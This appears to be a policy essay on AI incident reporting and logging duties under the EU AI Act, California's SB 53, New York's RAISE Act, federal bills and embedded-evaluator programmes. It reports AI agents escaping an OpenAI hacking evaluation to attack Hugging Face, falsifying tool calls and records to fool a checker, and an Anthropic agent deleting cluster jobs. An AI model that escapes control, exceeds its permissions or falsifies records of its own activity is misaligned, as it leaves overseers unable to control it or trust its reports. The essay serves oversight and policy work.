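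Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and the running of critical infrastructure. An agent that ranked job applicants in the EU would normally count, but one that can delete computing jobs on a company's most sensitive cluster would not, unless it also did something on the list.

Even for listed uses, Article 12 mostly states the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks, and doesn't require them to include details like the agent's instructions. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 break-in. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses.

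Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The definition covers only harm that has happened, so a near miss doesn't count. Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule would be useful for internal agents, because staff understandably want to shut everything down and rebuild it after an incident.

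A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the leading companies' models exceed. Article 55 requires providers of these models to keep track of, document and report serious incidents. "Keep track of" could imply a logging duty, since a company can't follow what an agent did without a record of it. On a more cautious reading, the company must only keep a file on each incident it learns about.

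The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories promise an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadlines for reporting other harms match those for high-risk systems. Signatories also promise a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

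That analysis would be hard to write without a transcript, so the code gives companies a good reason to log. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. But that rule doesn't help if a company never made a transcript or deleted it before anyone discovered the incident.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

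### Does the EU Act cover purely internal use?

The duties on general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the EU market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, says they should not apply to a company's own model if the use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

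On a narrow reading, a research model that never leaves the company falls outside these duties. A wider reading relies on the word "essential". If agents write and repair most of the code behind a commercial chatbot, the company could hardly provide the chatbot without them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines support this reading by counting essential internal use among the ways of placing a model on the market. The position is clearer for high-risk *systems*, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. Both models and systems still need a connection to the EU, which is harder to show for an agent that works only on American servers.

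The narrow reading gives an odd result for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have to report on the one in twenty or so agents that ran on a public model, but not on the rest, which ran on an internal one. A regulator could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached real systems, because the use was no longer purely internal. That seems right, but the law would then cover the agents only after they escaped, when it is too late to start logging them.

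### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids some of this uncertainty because it explicitly mentions internal use. Developers of the largest models must, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk, by default every three months. The state receives the company's conclusions in these summaries, but not the underlying transcripts.

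The threshold for reporting an incident is high. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

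The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Neither Anthropic's deleted jobs nor its false murder tip was near those thresholds. As far as is known, the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the deception test.

That test excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Some of the agents falsified tool calls, but the checker they were trying to fool did not exist. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this subverted OpenAI's monitoring or raised catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had kept no transcripts, the question might never have come up. Deception usually shows up as a difference between what an agent did and what it reported,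 so a company that has only the agent's reports could honestly conclude that it has nothing to tell the state.

SB 53 can create a logging duty indirectly. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a firm promise in the framework to log every agent session would be enforceable. The company could later weaken the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could also word the promise vaguely from the start. Anthropic's roadmap, for example, uses the phrase "moving toward" comprehensive logs, and a regulator could do little to enforce a promise worded that way.

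New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Sidhu and colleagues note that its amended version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version had used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. A company without searchable logs would probably have little more to report by then than a date and a description of the damage.

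### Federal proposals, Congress and the courts

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, compares three federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and create an AI regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

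The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This does little about a model that the company never plans to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The SAFE AI Act would help investigators the most. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Unlike today's evaluators, these would presumably not need a company's invitation, but they could still read only the records the company had kept. Liability could give companies more reason to monitor their agents, but also more reason to avoid storing evidence against themselves. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

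Congress can already subpoena documents, but neither a subpoena nor a court order can recover a session that nobody logged. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agent attacks in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Under federal court rules, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them, a judge can impose penalties, but the harshest require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

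### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Today, outsiders get most of their access to AI companies' records by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to its publications but cannot veto them.

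These terms are a clear improvement. Before the change, Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to write their October review under terms that let Anthropic veto its publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers of a critical review shouldn't have to rely on the company's restraint.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but the programme OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

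| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

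Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will assess several claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim is especially hard to check from incomplete records, because subversion could have been attempted in sessions that weren't logged. The assessors would first need to establish how much of its internal use OpenAI logs.

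METR's first assessment at OpenAI will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in training, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

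Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted findings.

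The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these terms. Companies often use their newest models before anyone else does, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce had investigated that attack under its current terms, it could have published results about only the small share of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some secrecy about unreleased models is reasonable, but OpenAI could protect their design and abilities without banning publication of every finding about how they behaved.

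Conversations with staff are also restricted. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the assessors seem able to speak to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo Research can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the assessors can say so.

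Investigators need staff messages for questions they can't answer from transcripts. For example, when on-call staff decided in June that the ExploitGym run didn't have to stop, their reasons were probably in a chat channel or an incident ticket. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend preserving records of oversight and approvals along with technical logs.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The point about standards is fair. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are none for access or reporting, and no settled way to fund the work. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. This could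 pay for many evaluators, but if much of Accenture's share of the work ends up depending on Anthropic's money, its independence will be harder to defend.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for security flaws, where early disclosure could help an attacker, but it makes less sense when assessors find that the company failed to log something, because the missing records can't be restored.

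### METR's case for root-cause investigations

Assessors who look for general weaknesses won't necessarily explain a particular incident. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* proposes investigations that would explain specific incidents. METR published it on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or at least reviewing it closely. The researchers would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether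 they would have gone further in other circumstances. Finally, they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes address the cause.

METR asks for four kinds of access:

- the models involved, so that researchers can try to reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
- interviews with staff;
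- the training data, which researchers would search with AI classifiers for similar behaviour.

In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts earlier, based on a narrower inquiry.

The six-day inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this, because the investigators couldn't run the internal model or examine its training. METR's new assessment of a training run may show how such behaviour arises, although it isn't an investigation of the attack. The model may still be available for a later investigation, since Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it.

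The main weakness of METR's proposal is that it depends on what a company chose to keep. Researchers with all four kinds of access could rerun the model that deleted Anthropic's cluster jobs and study its training, but they would have no transcript of the original session unless the company had saved it. To preserve such transcripts, a company would have to follow a logging rule long before it knew which session mattered.

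### What aviation does differently

Airliners must carry flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders. After an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes charge of the recorders. The board is independent of the regulator that certifies aircraft, it can subpoena evidence, and people suing for damages can't use its reports in court. Airlines and manufacturers help with its investigations but don't choose the investigators or set the questions, whereas OpenAI largely did in July.

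Retention has been a problem in aviation too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Later that year Congress required airlines by law to move to recorders that keep 25 hours.

The comparison with air crash investigations fails in several ways. Investigators nearly always know that a plane has crashed, whereas Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip. A flight data recorder stores a set list of measurements, while an agent's transcript can contain trade secrets, passwords or an employee's private questions. Aircraft of one type also stay in service for decades, so a finding about one crash can protect thousands of later flights, but an AI company may replace a model within months.

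Unlike an airliner, an AI agent may try to alter the records of its own activity. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, and METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security. Investigators also can't use a flight recorder to establish how often near misses happen across an airline. Aviation has separate reporting systems for near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

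### Whether reporting duties reward keeping fewer records

Suppose two companies each have ten reportable incidents in a year. One logs every session and discovers eight, while the other logs very little and discovers three, mostly through complaints. The first company files eight reports, answers the regulator's questions about each, and looks much more dangerous than the second. The second has not broken any reporting rule by failing to report the seven incidents it never discovered.

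Both California and the EU tie the duty to report an incident to what the company knows. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering the incident. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Under the EU rule, a company can't wait until it is certain of the link, but if it has no record of what its agents did, it may not suspect one at all.

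There is little sign so far that AI companies have cut their logging for this reason. The publicly known causes of gaps in Anthropic's logging are more ordinary, such as a badly designed setting or a privacy exemption. Anthropic also published an account of its deleted jobs, an incident that fell far below California's threshold.

The best reply to the worry is that companies need logs anyway, to repair agents, find intruders and defend themselves. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, litigants and insurers to ask which system took an action, under whose authority and with what permissions, and whether the company can reconstruct the sequence of events. A company that can't answer may pay more to settle a claim or buy insurance.

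Companies also can't count on remaining unaware of harm their agents cause, because outsiders may report it. Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems and went to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Once a victim comes forward, a company without logs can't show that the damage was smaller than claimed or that someone else caused it.

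This reply is convincing for harms that somebody notices, but much weaker for hidden harms, such as the leak of ChatGPT users' images. Nobody sues or complains to an insurer over a harm they don't know about, so a company faces no penalty for keeping few records of such activity.

A logging duty would fix this better than stricter reporting deadlines, partly because a regulator could check compliance without waiting for an incident. An inspector could pick a day, compare the amount of text the company's models processed with the transcripts it stored, and ask about the difference. A smaller step would be to require companies to state in every incident report how much of the relevant agent activity they had logged and who had approved any exemption. Anthropic would then have had to explain in its report on the deleted jobs why nobody was logging that employee's agents.
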